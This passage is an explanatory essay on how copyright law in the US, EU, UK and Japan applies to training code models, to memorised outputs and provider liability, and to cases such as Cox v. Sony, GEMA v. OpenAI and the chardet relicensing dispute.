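Under section 107, judges consider the effect on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". A programmer's wages are not part of that market. Suppose a bank programmer maintains a free library in the evenings, an AI company trains a model on it, and the bank uses the model to replace its programmers. If the library has as many users as before, the market for it has not suffered, even though its maintainer has lost a job. If the library were a paid product and customers switched to copies of it that the model produced, there would be a copyright injury even if the maintainer kept the job at the bank.

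Many programmers could not sue anyway, because in the United States an employer usually owns the code that its employees write at work. In the ROSS case, Westlaw's editors wrote the headnotes, but Thomson Reuters owns them. Montgomery-Reeves notes that Thomson Reuters used them to train its own AI search function, and copyright law did not require it to ask the editors. A software company can likewise train a model on its engineers' code and then dismiss the engineers without infringing the copyright in that code.

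The Third Circuit's reasoning about competitors does not change this. ROSS competed with Westlaw, a product that contained the headnotes ROSS had copied. A code model arguably competes with the programmers whose code it learned from, but they sell their time and skill, which are not copyrighted works. An AI company competes with the owner of a library only where people use the model's output instead of the library.

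The dilution theory comes closer to protecting workers because its supporters worry about the incentive to create. A novelist lives on royalties, so a judge who counts lost book sales also counts lost income. Someone could extend this to programmers by arguing that fewer people will write software if models push down their pay.

That extension would not work well for employees, who write code mostly for a salary, which copyright does not provide. It works better for a freelancer who keeps the copyright in a program and licenses it to several clients, because the freelancer loses a licence with each client. When a freelancer loses a commission to write something new, no existing work loses value.

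Finally, a judge might weigh unemployment as a public harm, just as the Supreme Court weighed public benefits in Google's favor. But the justices asked whether those benefits were related to copyright's concern with creating and spreading new expression. By that standard, a judge could consider job losses only if they led to less new expression, and an AI company would answer that its users are producing more software than before.

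### Two examples

A company sells a 40,000-line charting library for $800 a year. It publishes the source code on its website so that customers can check it for security flaws, but attaches no licence. Paying customers have a separate contract. An AI company downloads the source code and trains a code model on it.

The AI company also trains on a 40-line utility that turns "1500000" into "1.5 MB". The author published it under the MIT licence, and the company deleted the notice when it cleaned the data.

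| | Charting library, no licence | File-size utility, MIT licence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI company need fair use? | Yes. | Only if deleting the notice put its copy outside the licence. |
| Purpose | Favours the AI company, unless the judge sees the model as another way to get charts. | Favours the AI company, although a model saves programmers the same work as the utility. |
| Nature | Slightly favours the AI company. The library is functional and published, but 40,000 lines leave room for many choices. | Strongly favours the AI company. There are few sensible ways to write the function. |
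| Amount | The whole library. This counts against the AI company if it could have managed without it. | The whole utility, but little of it is protected. |
| Market effect | Depends on what the owner can prove. | Favours the AI company. The utility has no price, and anyone may already copy it for nothing. |
| Likely result | Training is probably fair. An output that reproduces much of the library is probably not. | Fair. |

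The charting library owner's evidence could change the result. A list of customers who left would not be enough if they now use new code the model wrote. Examples of the model reproducing long stretches of the library would be stronger evidence, as would a signed offer from another AI company to pay to train on the library. In a court within the Third Circuit, the AI company's position might also be much worse if it had advertised its model as a cheaper alternative to charting libraries, as ROSS did with Westlaw.

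The utility's author has almost no market to protect and would probably lose even if the model reproduced all 40 lines. The author's real complaint is the missing credit, which doesn't fit the fair use factors well. After *Doe v. GitHub*, it is also difficult to pursue as removal of copyright management information.

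## Do code models reproduce the code they were trained on?

Code models reproduce code from their training data, but not often. A ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily excuse those outputs, so both sides in a lawsuit would want to know how common they are.

### How often it happens

A matching output does not prove memorisation, which is a model's ability to reproduce particular training examples. A model may write an ordinary loop because it trained on thousands of similar ones, and it would write the same loop if any one of them had been missing. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), by Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, therefore compares two versions of each model, one trained on a particular set of files and one from earlier in training, before those files. It counts a function as memorised only if the later version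 reproduced it and the earlier one did not.

They tested the 32-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3 on functions in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. They also tested StarCoder (15 billion) and CrystalCoder (7 billion) on Python. For each function, they gave the model the line that names it and some of the code before it in the original file, up to 250 tokens in all. The model had to write the rest of the function.

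Meeus and colleagues then measured how much of the text was the same in the model's function and the original, and tested whether the two behaved the same way. For the behaviour test, a coding agent wrote about ten inputs for each function and ran both versions on them. The versions counted as equivalent if they did the same thing on at least 80% of the inputs.

The models reproduced 0.3 to 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word, and the behaviour of a further 0.3 to 3.4% in different text. The larger OLMo model reproduced behaviour in different text for 3.4% of the functions in Rust and C, and for about half that share in Java and Go. StarCoder and CrystalCoder did so for 0.5% or less.

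These percentages are for a selected set of functions, not all code. The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines and had another model pick out those with "meaningful logic", such as business rules that the author might want to protect. They used 5,000 of these functions from each dataset, or all of them if there were fewer. A random sample would have contained many more routine functions, which models often write correctly without having trained on them.

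#### Behaviour is not expression

In one of the researchers' examples, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities, and OLMo reproduced the same values in a completely different structure. Here is a simpler invented case. A shop's programmer writes:

```python
def delivery_fee(city):
    if city == "Leeds":
        return 4
    elif city == "York":
        return 6
    return 9
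```

A model trained on this function writes:

```python
FEES = {"Leeds": 4, "York": 6}

def delivery_fee(city):
    return FEES.get(city, 9)
```

The two functions always give the same answer, so they would count as a match in behaviour. But copyright does not protect the rule that delivery to Leeds costs 4. The shop can keep the rule as a trade secret unless it puts the code in a public repository.

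Most of the 3.4% is therefore probably not infringement, but some of it might be. A copy with every variable renamed can fall below the researchers' threshold for matching text and still infringe copyright if the function is long and distinctive enough.

The text measure has the opposite problem. About two thirds of the functions it flagged did not behave like the originals. Some shared only boilerplate, which nobody owns, but others shared documentation, which copyright can cover.

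Duplicates in the training data seem to explain much of the memorisation. Python functions that the larger OLMo model reproduced nearly word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the data, against 0.2 for ordinary functions. Those it matched only in behaviour had an average of 83 similar functions written differently, against 14 for ordinary functions. If a model has learned a piece of logic from dozens of programmers, it is hard to see how any one of them could claim the result.

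#### Are these figures too high or too low for commercial products?

The test may overstate the problem. Few users would start a prompt with the opening lines of somebody else's file. Meeus and colleagues also acknowledge that the later version of each model may have become better at programming, which would explain some of what they counted as memorisation.

However, the larger OLMo model reproduced behaviour 20 to 70% more often than the smaller one, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger than either. Meeus and colleagues also mention that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real bug fixes in open-source projects, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes nearly word for word. Those fixes are unusually famous, so this is weak evidence about obscure repositories, but it shows that the best models memorise code too.

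GitHub's estimate of less than 1% for ordinary use, repeated in its guide *Code referencing*, is a different measure because it includes matches with code that many people have written independently.

#### What differential privacy changed

Developers can reduce memorisation during training. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) tested differential privacy, which limits how far any single example can shift a model's weights and adds random noise to each update. They took six code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and trained them further on 25 popular Python repositories newer than the models, both with and without differential privacy. They then gave each model the first half of each of 3,000 short passages from the repositories and checked whether any of five attempts produced the second half.

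Without differential privacy, the models memorised licence texts far more often than anything else, and common, simple passages more often than unusual ones. With the mildest privacy setting, they memorised almost no import statements and about 70% fewer licence texts, though the 70% figure is rough because only about 21 of the passages (0.7%) were licence texts. Memorisation of control flow (loops and conditions) fell by only about 20%, and owners would care more about control flow than about import statements.

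The models scored about as well as before on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, with no significant loss. This is weak evidence, because with six models the statistical test could detect a change only if all six scores moved in the same direction. The training data was also only 2.6 million tokens, compared with 4.9 trillion in The Stack v3. Differential privacy protects one example at a time, so it gives much less protection to a file that appears in hundreds of repositories, unless the developer removes the duplicates first.

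### When does a matching output infringe?

The copyright owner has to show that the output copies protected parts of the original code. Two programmers who independently write the same function do not infringe each other's copyright, however close the match.

An AI company could defend itself with the method of Meeus and colleagues, which checks whether a version of the model that never trained on the owner's file also writes the function. If it does, the code probably follows from the task. OLMo reproduced 1.2% of one set of Python functions nearly word for word before it trained on the files containing them, and 1.6% afterwards. Looking only at the later version would have greatly overstated how many matches came from the new training data. The defence would fail, though, if the earlier version had trained on another copy of the same code.

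Then the court would filter out whatever copyright does not cover. Haviv and colleagues point out that judges decide this as of the time of the alleged infringement, so code that was once an original choice can lose protection after other programmers adopt it as a standard. Models memorise widespread code most easily, and its authors may therefore be least able to protect it. The exception is a distinctive file that many projects have copied whole, such as a popular library that programmers bundle with their own work. Model output would often match such a file, and its author would have a good claim.

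### Who is liable, the user or the provider?

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function, gets 200 lines of somebody else's library, and ships them in a product. The programmer's employer has copied and distributed the code and is liable, even if nobody there had heard of the library. The assistant's vendor may promise to pay such claims, but the employer has still infringed.

The assistant's provider could be liable for making the copy, which is direct infringement, or for contributing to the user's infringement.

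#### Direct infringement

US courts usually hold someone directly liable for a copy only if that person's voluntary act caused it. The owner of a photocopier is not liable just because customers use it to copy books. AI companies say they are in the same position because a user's prompt triggers every output.

Quizlet, a study website, won on this point against Barkley, whose study materials students had uploaded to the site. Quizlet's AI tools made summaries and study guides from the materials, but the court held that the students had caused any copying, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era*.

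That reasoning fits a coding assistant poorly, because Quizlet's users supplied the material that the AI repeated. A programmer who asks for a function supplies only a description, and the 200 lines come from a model whose developer chose the training data.

Film studios have made a similar argument against MiniMax, which makes the video generator Hailuo AI, alleging that its videos of their characters contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds that users had not asked for. A federal court refused to dismiss their claims in 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would make a valid claim. The law firm Quinn Emanuel considers it unsettled whether AI companies can be liable for direct infringement.

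#### Contributory infringement after *Cox v. Sony*

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder to hold a company responsible for what its users copy. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over its subscribers' illegal file sharing. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices about the file sharing but had cut off very few subscribers. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, 2026).

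The Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, or that it tailored the service to infringement, leaving no substantial lawful use. According to Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Thomas stressed that mere knowledge of infringement is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but would have left room for claims that a provider had aided and abetted infringement.

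Until then, copyright owners had usually relied on a broader test, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority opinion seems to reject that test. Under the broader test, owners of code could have sent GitHub a list of matching outputs and sued if Copilot kept producing them.

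The effect on AI cases was quick. The *New York Times* and the *Daily News* dropped their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. In August 2026 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed those claims for good and refused to let the newspapers add new contributory infringement claims against Microsoft (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

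Some claims have survived early motions to dismiss:

- MiniMax had advertised Hailuo AI with pictures and videos of the studios' characters, which could count as active encouragement.
- Authors accused Nvidia of giving customers scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. The judge looked at the scripts alone, not at the whole toolkit that included them, and found it plausible that they had no lawful use.
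- A photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about specific pictures, and Twitter allegedly ignored them all.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes the rulings on Nvidia and Twitter. The Twitter ruling is hard to reconcile with Thomas's remark about knowledge, although the judge noted that Cox had at least tried to discourage its subscribers from infringing. Disney and Warner Bros. are suing the image generator Midjourney, which argues that the studios need to show "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

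None of these routes to liability is much use against the vendor of an ordinary coding assistant. The vendor has no reason to advertise that the assistant can reproduce other people's libraries, and most of the code the assistant writes is lawful. The owner of the code will therefore have to show that the vendor itself made the copy, or sue the users. Another possible claim is vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can control the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The Supreme Court did not consider that claim in *Cox*, and the music companies had already lost on it in the appeals court.

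### Is the model itself a copy?

If a model's weights contain a copy of somebody's library, making or downloading the model would itself be infringement unless fair use excused it, so the owner wouldn't need to wait for an infringing output. Two papers from 2026 disagree about when weights contain a copy.

Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and Cooper, a Yale computer scientist, predict in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that US courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if a user can extract the work in a straightforward way. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

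Haviv and colleagues liken a model to an encrypted file and want judges to examine its outputs rather than the model itself. They also compare extracting training data to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes special tools and some idea of what was there.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since neither treats every trace of a work in the weights as a copy. They differ on works that are easy to extract from the model. Lemley and Cooper would call the model itself a copy of those works, while Haviv and colleagues would call only the output a copy.

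Lemley and Cooper have the better argument for this group, since a model that returns a whole library whenever asked for it by name works much like a JPEG file. But "straightforward" is a matter of degree. Chatbots and coding assistants usually choose each token partly at random, according to its probability. If a model gives every correct token in a 100-token passage a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole passage in about 37% of attempts. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 38,000 attempts. A small difference in training can therefore determine whether the model contains a copy under this test.

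Lemley and Cooper note that no US court has decided the question, although judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. Courts in Germany and England have reached opposite results, in cases about song lyrics and images respectively. The answer matters most to companies that publish their models' weights, because they can't recall downloaded copies or add filters to other people's servers.

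### Filters and provenance tools

Since June 2022, Copilot's users have been able to block suggestions that match 150 or more characters of public code, ignoring spaces, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). GitHub later added code referencing, which allows matching suggestions but shows users which repositories contain the same code and which licences may apply. Referencing is more useful than blocking to someone who wants to comply with an MIT licence, because they can see whose notice to include.

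Both tools have gaps. GitHub compares suggestions only with public repositories on its own site, so a library that its owner publishes elsewhere is not in the index. It doesn't check suggestions that appear as the user types if the user has altered them. Some Copilot products do not support blocking at all, according to GitHub's *Find matching code*. Renaming a variable every few lines would probably defeat a match of this length. Very short functions are also exempt, but they seldom contain much to protect. The insertion sort `seat_guests`, for instance, has only 125 characters without its comment and spaces.

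A filter might also help the vendor in court, as evidence that it discourages infringement. A copyright owner could reply that the filter proves the vendor knew its model reproduced code, but after *Cox*, knowledge alone does not make a company liable for its users' infringement.

Researchers are working on tools that can trace a model's output to its source in the training data even if names in the code have changed. In a tool built by Gurioli and colleagues, a small model first picks the 100 training snippets that look most like the output. A second program then ranks those by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from overlapping pieces of each text. In a test on 100,000 snippets, with some names replaced at random, the tool found the source more reliably than fingerprints alone for passages of 60 tokens or more. The improvement was at most 5.4%. The tool's main benefit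 is speed, because comparing fingerprints with billions of files takes too long.

The tool finds similar code but doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Using the tool also requires access to the training data, so an owner who suspects copying would usually have to sue first and ask for the data as evidence.

### The chardet dispute

All of this concerns outputs that resemble the original code. In March 2026, a dispute broke out over a program that an AI had rewritten to avoid that resemblance.

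Chardet is a widely used Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote it and released version 1.0 in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets proprietary programs use a library but requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the changes on the same terms. Dan Blanchard had maintained it for more than a decade. According to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, he had long wanted it in Python's standard library, but its licence prevented this.

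On 2 March Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, which he had rewritten from scratch with Claude Code, under the permissive MIT licence. It was 41 times faster than the old version and kept the same name and public functions. Two days later Pilgrim objected in a GitHub post titled "No right to relicense this project". *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes the wider question as whether rewriting code with a language model is a legitimate way to remove copyleft terms.

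The traditional way to replace a program safely is a clean room. One team studies the old program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. Blanchard's rewrite of chardet was not a clean room because he knew the old code well, and he acknowledges in *Chardet rewrite controversy* that Claude had also been exposed to chardet.

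But a clean room is only a way of proving that nobody copied, and the law doesn't require one. Pilgrim would still have to show that the new version contains protected expression from the old. *The Chardet Controversy* (Meeker) reports that Blanchard ran a plagiarism detector, which found less than 1.3% structural similarity with any earlier release and an average of 0.04%. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he saw no basis so far for requiring the new chardet to use that licence. He noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any copyrightable material that survived from the earlier versions.

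Fontana is probably right. Pilgrim's best remaining argument is that version 7.0.0 kept the names of the public functions, as Google did with Java. The Supreme Court excused Google partly because it had used the names on a new platform, whereas the new chardet replaces the old one in the same programs. Even so, chardet has so few public functions that there is little in their names to protect. ShiftMag objects instead that Blanchard should have released the rewrite as a separate project under a new name, but that is mostly not a copyright question.

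The dispute worries supporters of copyleft because a copyleft licence can bind only people who copy the code. Rewriting a library used to take so much work that most companies preferred to accept its terms or pay for another licence. Willison notes that coding agents can now do a version of this in hours. Even an owner who won a case over memorised code would have no copyright claim against a rewrite that copied none of the owner's code.

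## How does the law differ outside the United States?

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens usually governs a training run. Few countries have a defence as open-ended as fair use. In the European Union, a company that copies code without permission must rely on a fixed list of exceptions. Two of these, both in the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, concern text and data mining.

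### The EU's mining exceptions

The EU's copyright directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Article 3 lets universities, libraries and similar institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy works to mine them for any purpose, including profit, if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right to mine them. They may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, as the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) notes.

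EU law protects computer programs through a separate software directive. Article 4 expressly limits the rights in that directive, so it covers both copying and altering a program. Article 3 does not, so it doesn't cover programs. A university that trains a model on source code therefore has to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs, although under Article 3 it could ignore them if it trained on novels. Neither article permits anyone to publish the copies, so a European group couldn't rely on them to release a dataset like The Stack v3.

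Lawyers have disagreed about whether training a generative model counts as mining. Most of the legislators who wrote the directive were probably thinking of software that finds patterns in documents, not software that writes new ones. But the definition is broad, and Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) finds that courts in the EU have consistently treated AI training as mining. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, agrees, while the European Parliament is exploring whether to make AI developers buy licences, according to CEPA, a think tank.

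The EU's Court of Justice may settle the question in *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites and accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he added that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works.

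The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to, and they have not set a date for the judgment. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. But he rejects the main fallback argument against training, which is based on international treaties that allow exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with an owner's normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. An author could make an argument much like market dilution under this test, but Szpunar concludes that it does not change the meaning of Article 4.

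### Does a licence file opt out of training?

Article 4 lets others mine a work unless its owner reserves the right "expressly" and "in an appropriate manner". For online material, the reservation has to be machine-readable, and the directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. *A Thousand Times No* (2025), a journal article on opt-outs, notes that the meaning of nearly every one of these words is debatable.

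Owners of code without a licence have the simplest claim in the United States but a weaker one in the EU. A missing licence file does not expressly reserve their rights, so a model developer may copy the code under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

Ordinary open-source licences such as MIT and the GPL don't reserve mining rights either, since they don't mention mining. Adding an opt-out to such code would achieve little, because a model developer who could no longer use Article 4 could rely on the licence, which already lets anyone copy the code in-house. Opt-outs therefore matter mainly for code with no licence or with a source-available or non-commercial one.

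If the owner of such a repository writes "Nobody may use this code for text and data mining or to train AI models" in its LICENSE file, the reservation is express, but courts disagree about whether plain language is machine-readable. The law firm Garrigues reports that a Danish court accepted a written policy on a web page, while a Dutch court leaned towards asking whether software could detect and process the reservation in practice.

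In December 2025 the appeal court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiles image datasets. A photo agency's terms had banned automated copying in ordinary English, but the court held that this was not enough because the photographer had not shown that software could recognise and act on such a sentence in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar would accept a reservation in a website's terms if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Under either approach, the same wording might be ineffective for a copy made in 2021 but effective for one made today.

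Code owners can also argue that developers already use software to sort repositories by their licence files, so a developer can hardly claim that computers cannot read a file its own tools have read. But these tools mostly compare each file with a list of standard licences, and they may miss an unusual sentence.

A repository's settings help less. The most widely accepted opt-out, which Szpunar expressly approves, is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. But the file covers a whole site, and someone with a project on GitHub cannot edit GitHub's. An owner can block crawlers from a project's own website, but not from the GitHub copy or from other people's forks. In 2025 the web services company Cloudflare launched an extension of robots.txt with a separate option for AI training, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft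 plan to respect a similar shared signal, Cornelißen reports. Both have the same limitation for code. The European Commission asked for views on opt-out methods until January 2026, the law firm CMS notes. A label copied along with the code, as a licence file is, would suit programmers better than one tied to a web address.

### The AI Act's copyright duties

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, especially for finding and respecting opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Companies that release open-weight models under open licences are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

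Szpunar's suggestion that owners use the summary to check whether a developer has respected their opt-out will seldom work for code. The Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most material, so a programmer may learn that a company crawled github.com but not whether it took a particular repository.

Recital 106 in the preamble to the EU AI Act extends the copyright duty to every provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Its stated aim is to stop companies gaining an advantage from lower copyright standards elsewhere. The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026) concludes that a win for OpenAI in New York "would not travel".

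An American fair use ruling would not release OpenAI from the EU's AI Act, which requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to a recital in the Act, this duty applies wherever the model was trained, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself. A company could argue that EU copyright law does not apply to copying in California, so the company has nothing to comply with there. The Commission would answer that this reading makes the recital pointless. Even if the Commission is right, the duty does not help owners who have not opted out of training, and those who have opted out still cannot sue for infringement under the AI Act because only the Commission enforces the duty.

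### Does the model contain a copy?

Article 4 allows developers to copy works to analyse them, but it may not cover a model that has memorised those works. This was the issue when GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court accepted that compiling the training data was mining, but held that the memorised lyrics were unlawful copies, both inside the model and in its answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). In the court's view, mining takes information from a work, whereas this model had absorbed the works themselves. The judges compared the training data with ChatGPT's output and found the lyrics too long and complex to match by chance, without having to find them in the weights, according to PwC's *LG München*.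 They held OpenAI liable for the output.

The same reasoning would help the owner of a distinctive 200-line function that a code model reproduces on request, but not the author of a ten-line sorting function. In a 2012 ruling on statistical software, the Court of Justice held that EU copyright, like US copyright, does not protect what a program does.

OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. According to The Next Web, it may reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Förster (2026), a German law professor, reports that some scholars agree with the ruling on memorisation.

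A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy. The claim failed because Stable Diffusion had never stored any of Getty's pictures.

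The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich judges found that the model contained the lyrics, while Smith found that Stable Diffusion did not contain the pictures. A British programmer who could show that an open-weight code model had memorised a library might therefore have a claim under Smith's reasoning. The law firm Slaughter and May also reads Smith's ruling as applying only to models that do not store copies of the work in question.

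Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains none of the works it trained on. In December 2025 Smith allowed Getty to appeal on this point because it could affect AI models and "intangible articles such as software more generally", as Tobitt (2025) reports in the *Press Gazette*. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending. If Getty won, the owner of any code used in training could object to the import of the model without showing that it had memorised the code. But the effect might be limited to models that people download. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the web version of Stable Diffusion runs on servers outside Britain, so nobody imports its weights. The providers of most commercial coding assistants could make the same argument.

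#### Code that an assistant fetches while it works

Some coding assistants also search the web or public repositories while they work. The part of *Like Company* that the judges are most likely to decide concerns a similar practice, Gemini's retrieval of news pages to answer questions. In Szpunar's view, this can infringe if the chatbot gets around a paywall or another technical block, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Copyright does not protect the article's facts. He considers the provider responsible if such reuse of the wording is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

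That rule is much stricter than the US Supreme Court's in *Cox*, under which failing to stop users from infringing is not enough for liability. It may not carry over to code, though, because Like Company relies on a special right for press publishers, which programmers don't have, and does not claim copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

### The United Kingdom and Japan

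The UK left the EU before it had to adopt the 2019 directive, and its own exception is narrower. Section 29A of its copyright act lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial code model in Britain would therefore need a licence. As written, the law makes Britain one of the strictest places to train, but no court has ruled on the point because Getty withdrew its claim.

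In December 2024 the British government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it. In a report to Parliament in March 2026, the government said it no longer preferred this option, and it left the law unchanged while it gathered more evidence.

Japan has gone furthest toward permitting training. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example. It covers commercial use, and copyright owners cannot opt out.

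Japan's copyright exception for uses that don't involve "enjoying" a work fits training on code quite well. The Agency for Cultural Affairs takes enjoying a program to mean running it to get the benefit of what it does, and a developer who trains a model on source code doesn't run it. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, for example by copying a database that the owner sells for analysis. The Agency's 2024 guidance on AI also excludes training that aims to make a model reproduce the expression in particular works, such as another company's library.

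### One repository in three cities

A programmer publishes a 30,000-line timetabling library on GitHub without a licence. An AI company that has no connection with GitHub downloads it and trains the same commercial code model on it three times, once each in California, Munich and Tokyo.

| | California | Munich | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What excuses the training copy? | Fair use, if the company can prove it | Article 4, because the owner has not opted out | Article 30-4 |
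| What if the repository had a notice banning AI training? | Little changes, because fair use does not depend on the owner's consent | The company infringes if the notice was machine-readable | Little changes, because there is no opt-out |
| What if the model outputs 500 lines of the library on request? | The output probably infringes, and no court has decided whether the model does | The output infringes, and so does the model if the *GEMA* ruling stands | The output probably infringes, and the training may too if the company intended this result |

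The training is probably lawful in all three places if the owner doesn't object, but the company can be least sure of this in California, where a judge has to weigh four factors and the evidence on each. In Munich and Tokyo, it can check in advance whether an exception applies.

The notice makes a real difference only if the company trains in Munich, and even then the owner would have to show that the company's crawler could have interpreted it at the time. If the company trains in California and releases the weights, a German customer who downloads them makes a new copy in Germany. Article 4 would probably not excuse that copy if the model had memorised the library, because the customer wants to use the model, not to analyse the code inside it.

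## What would a finding of infringement cost an AI company?

A copyright owner who wins can ask for money, an order to stop the infringement, and the destruction of infringing copies. The amount depends heavily on when the owner registered the work with the U.S. Copyright Office. Few programmers register their code, so a company that lost a case over public repositories might owe most owners very little.

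### What a winning owner can claim

Section 504 of the Copyright Act, which appears in Stanford's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, lets the copyright owner choose between actual and statutory damages at any time before final judgment. An owner who chooses actual damages can also recover any profits the infringer made from the infringement that the damages do not already cover. Statutory damages are $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful.

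Actual damages for free software are usually small, because the owner has lost no sales and never charged for a licence. The owner can also claim the company's profits from the infringement. The owner only has to prove the company's revenue, and the company must then prove its costs and how much of the profit came from other sources. But nearly all the profit from a code model would come from sources other than any one owner's code. If a company made $10 billion in profit from a code model, and a court divided all of it equally among the 173 million repositories in a dataset the size of The Stack v3, each repository would get about $58.

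Owners who claim statutory damages do not have to prove any loss. The court makes one award per work, so the owner of a library gets a single award however often the company copied it. All the parts of a compilation count as one work, so a programmer who registered 300 small utilities as a collection might receive only one award. By contrast, the $9 billion estimate for missing copyright notices in the Copilot suit counted every output.

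According to Samuelson and Wheatland, US law gives "scant guidance" on where in the range an award should fall, and many awards have been arbitrary and inconsistent. A company that lost a case over training would argue that its infringement was not wilful, since two federal judges and the Department of Justice had considered similar training fair use. That argument would be much weaker if the company carried on after a court had ruled against it.

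The company might ask for the reduced minimum of $200, which is for infringers who had no reason to think they were infringing. According to the Copyright Alliance, this reduction is not available if the work carries a proper copyright notice. Most licence files include a notice, but code without a licence often has none, so the reduction is a greater risk for owners of unlicensed code than for owners who licensed their code for anyone to use.

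#### Injunctions and destruction

A judge can order the company to stop infringing. A final judgment can also order the destruction of infringing copies and of any articles that can be used to reproduce them.

A finding of infringement would clearly allow a judge to order a company to delete its training set, but it is less certain that a judge could order it to delete the model. If the weights contain a copy of the copyright owner's library, the model is an infringing copy. If they do not, the owner could argue that a model which reproduces the library is an article for making copies, but that argument fails for a model that never reproduces it. Judges do not have to grant either remedy, and they usually expect the owner to show that money would not be enough. A judge is unlikely to order the deletion of a model trained on billions of files if only a few thousand of them infringed.

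A finding of infringement could cost an AI company far more than damages if the company had to give up its model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. But copyright cases take years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by the time of the judgment. An order not to train future models on the same code would harm the company more.

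### Why registration matters

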